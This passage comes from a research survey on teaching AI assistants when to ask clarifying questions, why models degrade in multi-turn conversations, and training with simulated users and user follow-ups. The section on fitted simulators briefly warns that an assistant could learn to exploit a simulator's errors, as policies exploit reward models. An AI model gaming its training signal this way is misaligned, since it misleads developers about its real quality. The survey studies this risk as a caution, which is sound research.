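They also built a test, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat. To choose the requests, they trained a small model to predict from a user's message alone whether the user's next message would follow up, clarify or correct something. They kept requests for which the prediction was confident and correct. One of them reads, in full, "I need to remove a heart". An assistant passes if it asks the appropriate kind of question on requests that led to further work for the user, and answers the others without asking. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude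 3.5 Sonnet and other models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from random choice. They were right on 96% of the requests that needed no question, but on only 2% of those that did.

Llama 3.1 8B reached 54% when the same kind of predictor decided whether to add an instruction to ask. Since a similar predictor had selected the test requests, some of this gain may only show that the two predictors agree. The prediction is also hard to make for ordinary messages, on which the predictor scored 0.61 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

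### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the manager's request has two readings. There is a 60% chance that she wants gross figures and a 40% chance that she wants net. A correct report is worth 1 to her and a wrong one 0. Answering a question costs her 0.1 in time and patience, and after she has answered, the assistant gets the report right 95% of the time. The assistant's two options are then worth

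$$\text{guess: } 0.6 \qquad\qquad \text{ask: } 0.95-0.1=0.85$$

More generally, let $p$ be the probability that the most likely reading is correct, $q$ the success rate after a question and $c$ the penalty for asking. Asking is better than guessing when $q-c>p$. With these numbers, that is true only when $p$ is below 0.85, so an assistant that is 90% sure she wants gross figures should write the report without asking. If $p$ stays at 0.6, asking is better as long as $c$ is below 0.35.

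The answer also depends on what is at stake. Let $g$ be the difference in value between a right result and a wrong one, which has been 1 so far. Asking is then worth $(q-p)\,g-c$ more than guessing, so it pays when

$$p<q-\frac{c}{g}$$

Suppose the report is only a draft and the manager can correct a wrong guess with a short reply, so that $g$ is only 0.2. The limit then falls to 0.45. The likelier of two readings always has a probability of at least 0.5, which is above this limit, so the assistant should never ask. If the assistant is about to email the report to every regional head, $g$ might be 5, which raises the limit to 0.93.

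In *Navigating Rifts*, Shaikh and colleagues suggest this general approach of weighing uncertainty about the user's goal, and cite 1999 work on user interfaces by Eric Horvitz, one of their co-authors.

Training an assistant simply to ask more questions could make it worse than one that never asks, because needless questions lower its average score. Suppose 80% of requests are clear enough to carry out correctly without asking, and the other 20% are like the manager's. An assistant that never asks scores 0.92 per request on average. One that always asks scores 0.89, even if a question about a clear request does no harm beyond the 0.1 deducted for it. One that asks only when the request is unclear scores 0.97.

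A model doesn't learn this rule from ordinary preference comparisons. Suppose raters interpret the request in the same proportions as managers do, and each picks the next response they think is better. The 60% who have gross figures in mind see a finished, correct report and prefer it to a question. The other 40% see a wrong report and prefer the question, so the guess wins 60% of the comparisons.

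Showing raters how both conversations end doesn't change the outcome. The 60% still prefer the guess, because it gives them the same report without the interruption. They save only 0.1, while asking gives most of the others a correct report instead of a useless one, but a preference comparison counts every preference as one vote.

### What a wrong guess costs later

Guessing first makes sense if users can easily correct mistakes. But Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that corrections often fail because models recover badly from a wrong start.

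Researchers took 600 instructions from existing tests, including requests for Python functions, database queries and commands to other software, and split each one into pieces. In one arithmetic problem, the first piece is "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?", and later pieces give the number of snowballs he makes in an hour, the number he needs and how fast they melt. A user simulator, a language model that plays the user, revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models, the newest from early 2025, ten times on each instruction.

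The models' scores were an average of 39% lower when instructions were split across several messages than when they were given all at once. GPT-4.1 fell from 97% to 73% on Python functions, from 93% to 46% on database queries, and from 95% to 63% on software commands. Splitting the instructions removed little information, since models kept 95% of their original performance when they received all the pieces in one message. The models also often had several tries, because the conversation ended successfully as soon as any attempt was right.

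The models mainly became less reliable. A model's score on its better attempts (the 90th percentile over ten runs) fell by 16%, but the gap between its better and worse attempts more than doubled, to about 50 points. Even with the randomness in the output set to its minimum for both the assistant and the simulated user, a gap of around 30 points remained.

Laban and colleagues attribute the losses partly to models answering too soon. Models filled in missing details with assumptions, gave a complete solution, and then kept relying on it after the user supplied facts that contradicted it. Longer responses tended to contain more assumptions. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek R1, wrote responses about a third longer than the others and lost just as much. In the ask-or-guess calculation, $g$ therefore has to include more than the effort of typing a correction, because the assistant may still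 produce a report shaped by its first guess after the manager writes "net, please".

When each message repeated everything the user had revealed so far, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59% to 65%, still far below the 93% it scored on complete instructions.

Newer models have the same weakness. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%. The biggest improvement was in Python, where some models lost only 10% to 20%. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also found losses with every retrieval method it tested, partly because splitting a question across messages changes which documents the search finds, even when the content is the same.

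Scores also fall in conversations written by real people. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on patients' questions and follow-up questions. GPT-5's average score was 75 out of 100 on the opening question and 59 on the next. The follow-up questions may have been harder, so the result doesn't show that the conversation alone caused the drop.

Training can recover much of the loss in Laban's test. *Found in Conversation* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to wait until it had all the information, then answer as it would have if given the complete instruction at once. The model's success rate on the split instructions rose from 45% to 72%.

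In Laban's test, though, the user supplies every missing piece without being asked, so the model only has to wait. A manager who thinks her request is complete won't add "net" on her own. The ColBench programming task is closer to her case because its simulated user reveals details in answer to questions. GPT-4o did far better on that task when it could ask them.

### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

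Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that models guess instead of asking because annotators judge a clarifying question before anyone has answered it. To fix this, they continue the conversation for one more exchange and label the question by the answers it leads to.

The method uses factual questions that people typed into Google, which often have several acceptable answers depending on what the person meant. For each acceptable answer, it simulates a user who wants that answer. The model writes six clarifying questions and one direct answer. The simulated users reply to each clarifying question according to the answer they want, and the model then answers each user. The score for a clarifying question or direct answer is the share of users who get the answer they want. These scores determine which response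 in each pair is preferred, and DPO trains the model on the pairs.

In the sales example, the guess satisfies 60 managers in 100 and the question satisfies 95, so the method labels the question as better. Counting satisfied users avoids the problem with votes, where the 60 would have outvoted the 40. But the method barely penalizes asking, which amounts to setting $c$ close to zero. A direct answer wins ties, and a question wins if it satisfies even one more user, however many others it delays.

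The results for Llama 3 8B are typical of the three models in the experiment. F1 measures the overlap between the answers users got and the answers they wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Model's turns per conversation | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 1 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, imitating example questions | 2 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with a single-turn reward model | 2 | 30.9 |
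| Always asks, DPO on the resulting answers | 2 | 36.5 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO on the resulting answers | 1.57 | 29.1 |

Judging questions by the resulting answers added four to six points over the single-turn reward model on all three base models. The model that could choose whether to ask took fewer turns, but on all three it scored lower than the version trained with the single-turn reward model, though higher than the one that always answered directly.

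The model also wasn't very good at choosing when to ask. The method was much more successful at teaching it what to ask. The Llama 2 version answered 44% of questions directly and scored 24.3, compared with 23.4 when the researchers picked the same share of questions at random for direct answers. A narrower test measured whether the model answered directly when the question was unambiguous and its direct answer was right. It did better there, with 62% accuracy against 55% for random choice.

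Part of the difficulty may be that the ask-or-guess rule requires a good estimate of $p$. Zhang and colleagues note that models with only pretraining tend to give fairly accurate probabilities for their answers, but RLHF tends to destroy this accuracy. The training that makes a model useful as an assistant may therefore also make it worse at judging when a guess is safe.

The simulated users were also unrealistic, because the program that wrote their replies had access to the answer each user wanted, while someone who types a factual question into a search engine usually doesn't know the answer. The researchers threw out replies that contained the answer, but subtler hints could have remained. Always asking a clarifying question raised Llama 3's score from 31.2 to 42.9 even on questions with only one accepted answer. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that clarifying questions can help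 a model recover the right answer even when the request is unambiguous, but hints in the replies could also have raised the score.

### Rewarding the question itself

Judging each question by its eventual result takes a lot of computation, and a long final document is hard to score. Several methods from 2025 instead reward the question directly.

*SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) trains Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to make hotel, train and restaurant bookings for simulated users. The reward has two parts. The first gives full marks for format if a response contains a section of reasoning followed by a clarifying question. For the second, a language-model judge rates the question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and whether it moves the task forward. Neither part depends on whether the booking succeeds. Training uses GRPO with no KL penalty.

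| Model | Successful bookings | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompting only | 25.6% | 8.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.8% | 7.3 |
| DPO | 45.7% | 5.9 |
| SpeakRL | 46.2% | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, prompting only | 44.1% | 6.3 |

Good questions made the conversations shorter, presumably because the assistant had fewer mistakes to correct. But the table doesn't show that rewarding questions works better than learning from results. The DPO model trained on pairs in which a conversation with a clarifying question succeeded and one without it failed, and it did about as well as SpeakRL. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training conversations, judged the questions and played the user, so the policy may have learned to ask in a way that suits that model. The training and test tasks also came from the same part of MultiWOZ.

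Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in their reward discourages needless questions. The format score encourages them, because a response without a question loses some marks even when the request is clear. Conversations took fewer turns, which suggests that this did little harm in a test with many ambiguous requests. It could do more harm in ordinary use, where most requests may not need a question.

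A different approach is to reward a question for the uncertainty it removes. Sun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning*, did this for an assistant, Nous, that helps people specify scientific diagrams. They described each diagram by a list of attributes, such as its layout and colours, and estimated from 1,000 published diagrams how common each value is. The uncertainty about an attribute $V$ is its entropy,

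$$H(V)=-\sum_v P(v)\log_2 P(v)$$

and a question earns the total entropy of the attributes that the user's answer settles. This reward requires no human labels and no separate reward model. A question about something nearly everyone wants the same way earns almost nothing, which discourages some needless questions.

But entropy doesn't measure how much the answer matters. If the same formula were used for sales reports, settling the 60–40 choice between gross and net figures would score 0.97 bits. Settling the colour of the chart, with four equally common options, would score 2 bits, even though the manager cares much more about getting the right figures. Sun and colleagues chose not to weight the attributes, reasoning that entropy already directs the assistant to whatever varies most. Their formula therefore leaves out the $g$ in the ask-or-guess calculation.

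In *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) rewarded an assistant for asking questions that bring out information the user has not mentioned. They used writing tasks from 266 professionals in 25 fields, including medicine and law. The assistant saw the goal of the task and the input facts. The simulated user could see the recommended procedure and the required format, but the assistant could not. The assistant could ask up to five questions, and each earned a reward of 1 if the answer drew on any hidden sentence and 0 otherwise. GPT-4o then wrote the document from what the assistant had learned.

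A language-model judge scored each document by the share of the format requirements it met. Qwen2.5-7B's questions led to an average score of 0.50 before training and 0.65 afterwards. The gain was large in the humanities (from 0.45 to 0.71) and small in technology (from 0.48 to 0.53). Imitating example conversations lowered the average score to 0.46.

Three people with graduate-level backgrounds also compared the trained model with o3-mini on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. For outlines of the finished documents, the figures were 50% and 22%. They were told to judge how inspiring a question would be in a brainstorming session, which is different from whether a busy person would want to answer it.

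For example, when the task was to plan maths lessons for a class of six- and seven-year-olds, the trained model asked the user how it could create a flexible framework that adapts to the pupils' engagement. A simulated user with access to the recommended procedure can answer that easily, but a real teacher might reply that she wanted the assistant to work that out. The question would count as a success under Huang and colleagues' reward, which has no penalty for the user's effort and doesn't separate what only the user knows from what the assistant could have worked out.

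## Practising with simulated users

In most of the experiments on crediting turns and asking questions, a language model played the user, mainly because of the cost of using people. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of training on simulated conversations and a study that tested the resulting assistant with people. Participants earned $10 per conversation, which took 28.4 minutes on average. Each conversation had at least eight exchanges, so an exchange took at most about three and a half minutes on average and cost at most $1.25.

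To make training data for a similar writing task, the researchers ran 500 simulated conversations with 2,303 turns. At each turn they compared at least two possible responses and continued the conversation three times from each, for up to two more exchanges, which makes about 14,000 continuations. With people in place of the simulated users, these would have taken about 1,600 hours and cost about $35,000 at the study's rates. Further training would need new conversations whenever the policy changed, and people would have to deal with the mistakes of a half-trained assistant.

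A user simulator's prompt usually contains a hidden goal, instructions about style, and the conversation so far. In CollabLLM's writing task, the simulator was GPT-4o-mini and the hidden goal was a finished article. The style instructions were to make little effort, be vague at first, show only as much knowledge as the user would have, and occasionally misspell a word or get a date wrong. Before each reply, the simulator wrote private notes on what the assistant's draft still lacked. It ended the conversation with a fixed stop signal when the goal was met or the assistant seemed unable to help.

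For the sales report, the hidden goal could be a one-page report with net figures that a manager had accepted. The simulator would open with "a short report on last quarter's sales" and answer "net" if the assistant asked which figures to use. If the assistant sent gross figures, the simulator would complain.

### Scoring a response by the conversations that follow

CollabLLM scores a response by its multiturn-aware reward, which is the average score of the conversations that could follow it. If $z$ is the hidden goal and $f$ is a possible continuation, the reward of response $y_h$ in conversation $x_h$ is

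$$\mathrm{MR}(y_h\mid x_h,z)=\mathbb{E}_{f}\big[R^*(x_h,y_h,f\mid z)\big]$$

The assistant and the simulator produce the continuations by talking to each other. Like REFUEL, the method estimates a turn's value by sampling, but it stops each continuation after at most $w$ exchanges to save computation. The score of a conversation has three parts:

$$R^*=S-\min(\lambda T,\,1)+I$$

$S$ measures task success by comparing the result with a reference. $T$ is the number of tokens the user has to read and write, and $I$ is a language-model judge's rating of interactivity, from 0 to 1. In the writing task $\lambda$ is 0.0001, so the penalty for a thousand tokens is 0.1.

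Suppose the assistant asks the manager whether she wants gross or net figures, and the program samples three continuations, as CollabLLM does.

| Continuation | Task success | Tokens | Interactivity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 800 | 0.9 | 1.82 |
| 2 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.70 |
| 3 | 0 | 1,200 | 0.8 | 0.68 |

The question's reward is the average, 1.40. If writing the page without asking first leads to a usable report in only one of three continuations and gets lower ratings for interactivity, its average might be 0.58. The question then becomes the preferred response in a DPO pair.

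Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way on document writing, coding and competition mathematics. They compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt to ask questions. The trained model in the table is the version that used DPO on its own new responses.

| Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document: overlap with the article | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
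| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics: problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Interactivity (document) | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Interactivity (code) | 22 | 34 | 52 |
| Interactivity (mathematics) | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The paper summarises these results as improvements of 18.5% in task performance and 46.3% in interactivity over the prompted model. Both figures are averages of relative changes, and the task scores themselves rose by two to four points. The gain in interactivity is partly to be expected, because the model was trained to earn high ratings for interactivity from a judge.

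Wu and colleagues trained on the writing task with $w$ set to 1, 2 and 3 to find out how many future exchanges the reward should cover. They also tried three rewards that covered none: a judge's rating of helpfulness, task success alone, and the full formula applied only to the response itself. Including future exchanges in the reward led to better documents, shorter conversations and more interactivity. Longer windows generally helped but required more computation, and they chose a window of two exchanges.

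In one of their coding examples, the user asks for a Python function that splits a text file into words, without giving details. One response supplies a function straight away, assuming the user wants lower-case text with common words removed. Another asks about such choices. The helpfulness judge prefers the immediate function. Task success is zero for both responses, since the function is wrong and the question contains no code. With look-ahead, the question gets a much higher reward, especially when $w$ is 2 or 3, because the continuation includes the user's answer and the correct function.

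A short window can still miss the benefit of a question. In the earlier five-turn sales conversation, the assistant asked its question in the first turn and wrote the page in the fourth. A two-exchange look-ahead would end before there was a page to score.

The trained model also asked more questions on a task outside its training, which was to answer questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the untrained model. But it also did so on 28% of clear questions, up from 10%. At these rates, the untrained model makes the right choice more often if fewer than a third of the questions are ambiguous. (This counts a needless clarification as just as bad as a wrong guess, which is usually too harsh.)

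### What people thought of the trained assistant

Wu and colleagues recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants, then rated the document and the experience from 1 to 10.

According to the paper, the trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6%, but it does not specify whether this is relative to the untrained model or the prompted one. People spent 10.4% less time with the trained assistant than with the untrained model, and 15.6% less than with the prompted one. Of those who used the trained assistant, 57% gave their document a score of at least 9, compared with 39% of those who used the untrained model. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything". Another wrote that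 the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". One user of the trained assistant also had to repeat information.

Participants were told to answer the assistant's questions and complete at least eight exchanges, which probably favoured an assistant that asks questions. Ordinary users can ignore a tiresome question or leave. Even so, the study is evidence that practice with a simulator can produce an assistant that people like better. All the training used the same simulator, so the study can't show how much the simulator's realism mattered.

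### Changing only the simulator

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, against different user simulators. They kept the judges, the scoring rubric and the training algorithm (GRPO) the same.

All the simulators came from one 14-billion-parameter model. In the simplest simulator, the model played a user, following a prompt adapted from CollabLLM's. Two others were more realistic. Both started each conversation with a real person's opening message, and one also gave the simulated user a randomly chosen personality, such as an impatient one.

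They also made a fitted simulator by fine-tuning the model on about 269,000 WildChat conversations. They used ordinary next-token training, but only on the user's messages and a marker for the point where the person left. The prompt contains a short summary of what the person wanted, which serves as the hidden goal. The simulator learns its style and when to stop from the data, so it needs no style instructions. In one of these conversations, the user asks to turn a website into a PDF, gets a list of steps, writes "Can you do that for me?", and leaves when the assistant apologises that it can't.

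The researchers then recruited 283 people for writing tasks like those in the CollabLLM study. At each turn, a participant saw responses from two assistants side by side and chose which one to continue from. Each conversation lasted at least five turns.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fitted simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
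| Trained with fitted simulator, against trained with role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

So practising with the simplest role-playing simulator gave no detectable benefit. Suh and colleagues also had language-model judges compare the assistants on 1,024 real requests not used in training. Here practising with the simplest simulator helped a little, giving a win rate of 55% over the untrained assistant. Real openings and random personalities raised this to 61%, and the fitted simulator raised it to 68%. The fitted simulator's advantage over simple role-play was largest in creative writing. In mathematics and coding there was no clear difference, perhaps because success there depends less on how the assistant deals with the user.

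Suh and colleagues blame a mismatch between training and use. The user's replies affect what the assistant sees next, so the choice of simulator determines which conversations the assistant practises. Role-playing models tend to write cooperative, well-organised and predictable replies, while people rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated. An assistant trained only with role-playing models will meet situations in real use that were missing from its training.

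They checked this by pairing each trained assistant with simulators it had not practised with. The table gives judges' scores out of 100. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because some simulators make it easier to score well.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing simulator | Trained with fitted simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
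| Fitted | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fitted to later conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

When tested with the role-playing simulator, both trained assistants gain 20 points over the untrained one. When tested with the fitted simulators, the assistant that practised with role-play gains only 12 points, while the other gains nearly 22. Earlier projects usually tested an assistant with the same kind of simulator that had trained it, so they would have missed this difference. In a related comparison of an assistant trained with the fitted simulator and one trained with role-play with real openings, the gap also grew as conversations went on.

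### Larger and better simulators

When Suh and colleagues replaced the best role-playing simulator with newer models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the trained assistants did not improve significantly. Their win rates over the untrained assistant were 60% and 63%, compared with 61% before. Fitted simulators did produce better assistants at the largest size, with a win rate of 68% at both 7 and 14 billion parameters and 75% at 32 billion. The researchers suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently without becoming more like a real user, while a larger fitted model learns the pattern of real messages more accurately.

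Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, similarly found that more capable models were not consistently better at writing what a user would write. They had 11 open models answer a question and then write the user's next message, with no goal or role-playing instructions. In the Qwen3.5 family, accuracy on school arithmetic problems rose from about 42% for the smallest model to 97% for the largest. Yet when the models always chose the most likely next token, five of the eight never wrote a user message that reacted to the answer. Typical failures were repeating the original question or continuing to write as the assistant. With more random sampling, the share of messages that reacted to the answer reached 22% for one model. Training a 2-billion-parameter model with CollabLLM's method made it write sensible user messages more often, although the training rewarded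 only the assistant's responses.

Developers can also train the simulator with reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that a score of 0.6 does little to explain why a simulated user was too polite. In their method, a language-model judge also writes a critique, the simulator tries again with the critique in its prompt, and GRPO trains on both attempts. After training, the simulator no longer needs the critique. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.93 on one test of user simulation, compared with 0.86 after ordinary GRPO and 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

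A high score on such a test doesn't guarantee that training with the simulator will produce a good assistant. Suh and colleagues argue that developers should judge a simulator by how people respond to an assistant trained with it, though they admit this is expensive to measure. As a cheaper check, they recommend testing the assistant with simulators it wasn't trained with.

The fitted simulator in this experiment learned from people's replies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. As training changes the assistant, its responses may become unlike any those people saw, and the simulated replies may become unrealistic. The assistant could then learn to exploit the simulator's errors, much as a policy exploits errors in a reward model. Suh and colleagues suggest starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, or periodically collecting new conversations and refitting the simulator.

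### Why the two user studies may disagree

CollabLLM's simulator was also a role-playing model, and people preferred the assistant trained with it. Suh and colleagues used nearly the same prompt and similar writing tasks but found no benefit. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

CollabLLM's reward penalised length and included a bonus for interactivity, which could make an assistant quicker and more engaging to use even if the simulated replies were unrealistic. Suh and colleagues relied on judges' ratings of response quality.

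CollabLLM's first training conversations also used GPT-4o, a much stronger model than Llama, as the assistant. Llama may have learned good habits by imitating GPT-4o, and the simulator may have contributed less than it seems. In the later experiment, the assistant learned only from its own responses.

CollabLLM's look-ahead was short as well. An unrealistic simulator can do less damage in two exchanges than in a whole conversation of up to five, since each odd reply changes what comes next. (This is also why Suh and colleagues suggest short simulations.)

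Finally, the two studies asked people to do different things. CollabLLM's participants worked with one assistant throughout and then rated the experience, so their ratings could reflect whether a question had improved the document. The later study had participants choose between two responses at every turn. Someone comparing a clarifying question with a finished draft may well choose the draft, as raters do when they judge single responses. The conversation then continued from the chosen response, so each assistant also had to work with text the other had written.

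Neither paper separates these explanations. Training CollabLLM's assistant with its own reward against a fitted simulator would help separate them. For now, the results are compatible, because CollabLLM's complete method improved on an untrained model, and a more realistic simulator made a clear difference when everything else stayed the same.

### Predicting the reply before sending a draft

A simulator normally supplies only the next message and a basis for the reward. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, also use its replies to teach the assistant what a user is likely to object to. ("Theory of mind" is the psychological term for working out what other people know, want and intend.)

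At each turn the assistant chooses to ask a question, write a draft, or submit its last draft as final. If it writes, it first produces a draft that the user doesn't see and predicts the user's reply. Fixed rules classify the predicted reply as satisfied or unsatisfied. If the reply is unsatisfied, the assistant revises the draft and predicts again, up to three times, before showing the draft to the user.

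Suppose the manager asked for one page and the first draft runs to two. The assistant might predict that she will reply "I said one page" and shorten the draft before she sees it. Prediction is less useful for choosing between gross and net figures if nothing in the conversation indicates which she wants. Zeng and colleagues point out that revising based on such a guess would only make the assistant overconfident, and that it should ask instead.

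During training, the simulator replies to the draft that the assistant shows and, afterwards, to each draft it discarded. The assistant learns to give these replies a higher probability. For a draft $d$ and the simulator's reply $u$, which has $|u|$ tokens, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GRPO}}-\omega\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|u|}\log\pi(u\mid x_h,d)\right]$$

where $x_h$ also includes any earlier drafts and predictions from the same turn. The weight $\omega$ has a limit, so that learning to predict replies never changes the parameters more than half as strongly as the GRPO part does. The GRPO reward is the task score minus a small penalty for the number of turns and the length of the messages.

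The assistant was Qwen3-8B, and the simulator was Qwen3-32B. The scores below are the percentage of mathematics problems solved, the percentage of unit tests passed, and the overlap between the finished document and a reference article.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| GRPO with no hidden drafts | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Hidden drafts, without training on replies | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
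| Full method | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

Training on replies raised the three scores by between one and four points. These gains are not much larger than the sampling error, but all three scores also rose in a second comparison that left out the length penalty. Simulated users also sent 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing.

The assistant almost stopped asking questions in mathematics and coding, but still asked in about a third of its writing turns. The researchers think this is because the mathematics problems were complete and the coding requests nearly complete, while the writing requests left out most of what the user wanted. Scores fell on all three tasks when the researchers changed the training to keep questions frequent.

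No people took part in these experiments, and Zeng and colleagues call a study with human users the most important next step. Suh and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because this assistant learns to predict the habits of one role-playing simulator. The simulator is also given reference information about the task, so its reply to a faulty solution can contain evidence about the right answer. A manager who doesn't know the correct regional total couldn't provide that evidence. Some of the gain may also come from learning to spot errors in general.

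### Tests with simulated customers

Developers also use simulated users to test finished assistants. A widely used example is τ-bench (tau-bench), which Yao and colleagues published in 2024. It tests customer-service agents on 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, such as returning an order or changing a reservation. A language model plays the customer, with instructions about what the customer wants. The agent talks to this customer, looks up and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's rules.

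According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), an agent passes a task if the database ends up exactly as in the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required information, which a program checks by searching for particular strings of text. This scoring takes little compute and doesn't depend on a judge's taste. But an agent that needs twenty messages gets the same score as one that needs four, and a rude or confusing agent can pass. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) also notes that later audits found problems with some of the tasks and their scoring.

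A successor from 2025, τ²-bench, lets the simulated customer act as well as talk. In its telephone-support tasks, the agent has to guide the customer through changing settings on a phone. More of what the customer reports therefore depends on the state of the phone, but a language model still writes the customer's messages.

An unrealistic simulator can rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose agent A completes 80% of tasks when customers give their order number at the start and 40% when they don't, while agent B completes 70% and 60%. If simulated customers leave the number out 10% of the time, A completes 76% of tasks and B 69%. If real customers leave it out 40% of the time, A completes 64% and B 66%.

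*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* describes a way to measure differences between simulated users and people. People replace the simulator while the agent, tasks and scoring stay the same, and both people and simulators then complete a survey about the agent. Suh and colleagues cite it as finding that stronger models do not necessarily simulate users more faithfully. *Lost in Simulation*, which also uses τ-bench, describes simulated users in its subtitle as "unreliable proxies for human users".

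A good τ-bench score is therefore evidence that an agent can follow rules and make the right changes for the kind of customer the simulator plays. To estimate how well it would serve a company's real customers, developers would also need to know how those customers behave. Suh and colleagues doubt their fitted simulator could be used here, because it learned from open-ended chats and would struggle with the long, detailed instructions a τ-bench customer has to follow. They think fitted simulators for this setting will need recordings of people dealing with customer service agents, and *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* has begun to collect them. But the people in those recordings are carrying out assigned tasks, and someone with a real flight to change may be less patient and less sure what to ask for.

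## Learning from what users write back

Developers can also train an assistant directly on what real users write after seeing a response. Suppose the assistant has sent the manager a page of gross figures, and she replies, "The totals should be net of returns, because the regional heads' bonuses depend on net sales." Her reply shows what was wrong, why it matters and how to correct it, whereas a low rating would not have shown whether she disliked the figures, the length or the chart.

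A choice between two responses carries at most one bit of information, and a five-point rating at most 2.3 bits. A sentence can carry far more, but no formula turns it into a reward. Most methods for using a follow-up message, which the user writes after seeing a response, instead put the message in a language model's prompt and learn from how it changes what the model would write.

### Fine-tuning on revised responses

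An early version of this idea used comments from paid annotators. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, had annotators read machine-written summaries of 5,000 Reddit posts and describe the most important shortcoming of each in their own words. An instruction-following version of GPT-3 then wrote five revisions of each summary, with the comment in its prompt. The researchers asked the same model whether each revision improved on the original and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". Finally, they fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the chosen revision from the post alone, so it had to learn to avoid such shortcomings without a comment.

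The model often failed to use the comments. Crowd workers judged that the chosen revisions fixed the annotator's main complaint 57% of the time, compared with 50% for revisions picked at random and 31% for revisions written without the comment. Smaller models were much worse at following corrections. When asked to delete particular words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model got it exactly right 38% of the time and the next largest 8%.

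GPT-3 fine-tuned on revisions wrote summaries that beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons. Fine-tuning on human-written summaries gave 28.9%, but the gap is no larger than its standard error. Selecting the best of 64 summaries with a reward model trained on ordinary preference comparisons worked better than any of the fine-tuning methods. With the same selection, the model trained on revisions matched human writers, winning 50.8% of comparisons. The model therefore seems to learn somewhat different things from comments and comparisons.

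### Corrections in ordinary conversations

Annotators are expensive, but users correct responses for their own reasons. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify user messages in WildChat. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% repeated an earlier request with a complaint, a clarification or new detail, and 5% repeated the request unchanged. Only about 1% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages were attempts to improve an earlier response.

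Users' replies have no labels, and the meaning of many depends on the conversation. "Shorter" is a complaint after a two-page report, but could be an answer if the assistant has just asked how long the report should be.

### Scoring the same response in hindsight

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares the probability a model assigns to its response with and without the user's follow-up message in the prompt. The method requires no labels or revised responses.

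Let $x$ be the conversation up to the response, $y$ the response, and $u$ the user's follow-up. A program first computes the probability that the model gives to each token of $y$. It then adds $u$ to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer, and computes the probabilities of the same tokens again. The model doesn't write anything new. The training signal for token $l$ is the log ratio

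$$A_l=\log\frac{\pi(y^l\mid x,u,y^{<l})}{\pi(y^l\mid x,y^{<l})}$$

where $y^{<l}$ stands for the earlier tokens of the response. Training uses this signal as the token's advantage, as in PPO, so a negative signal makes the token less probable.

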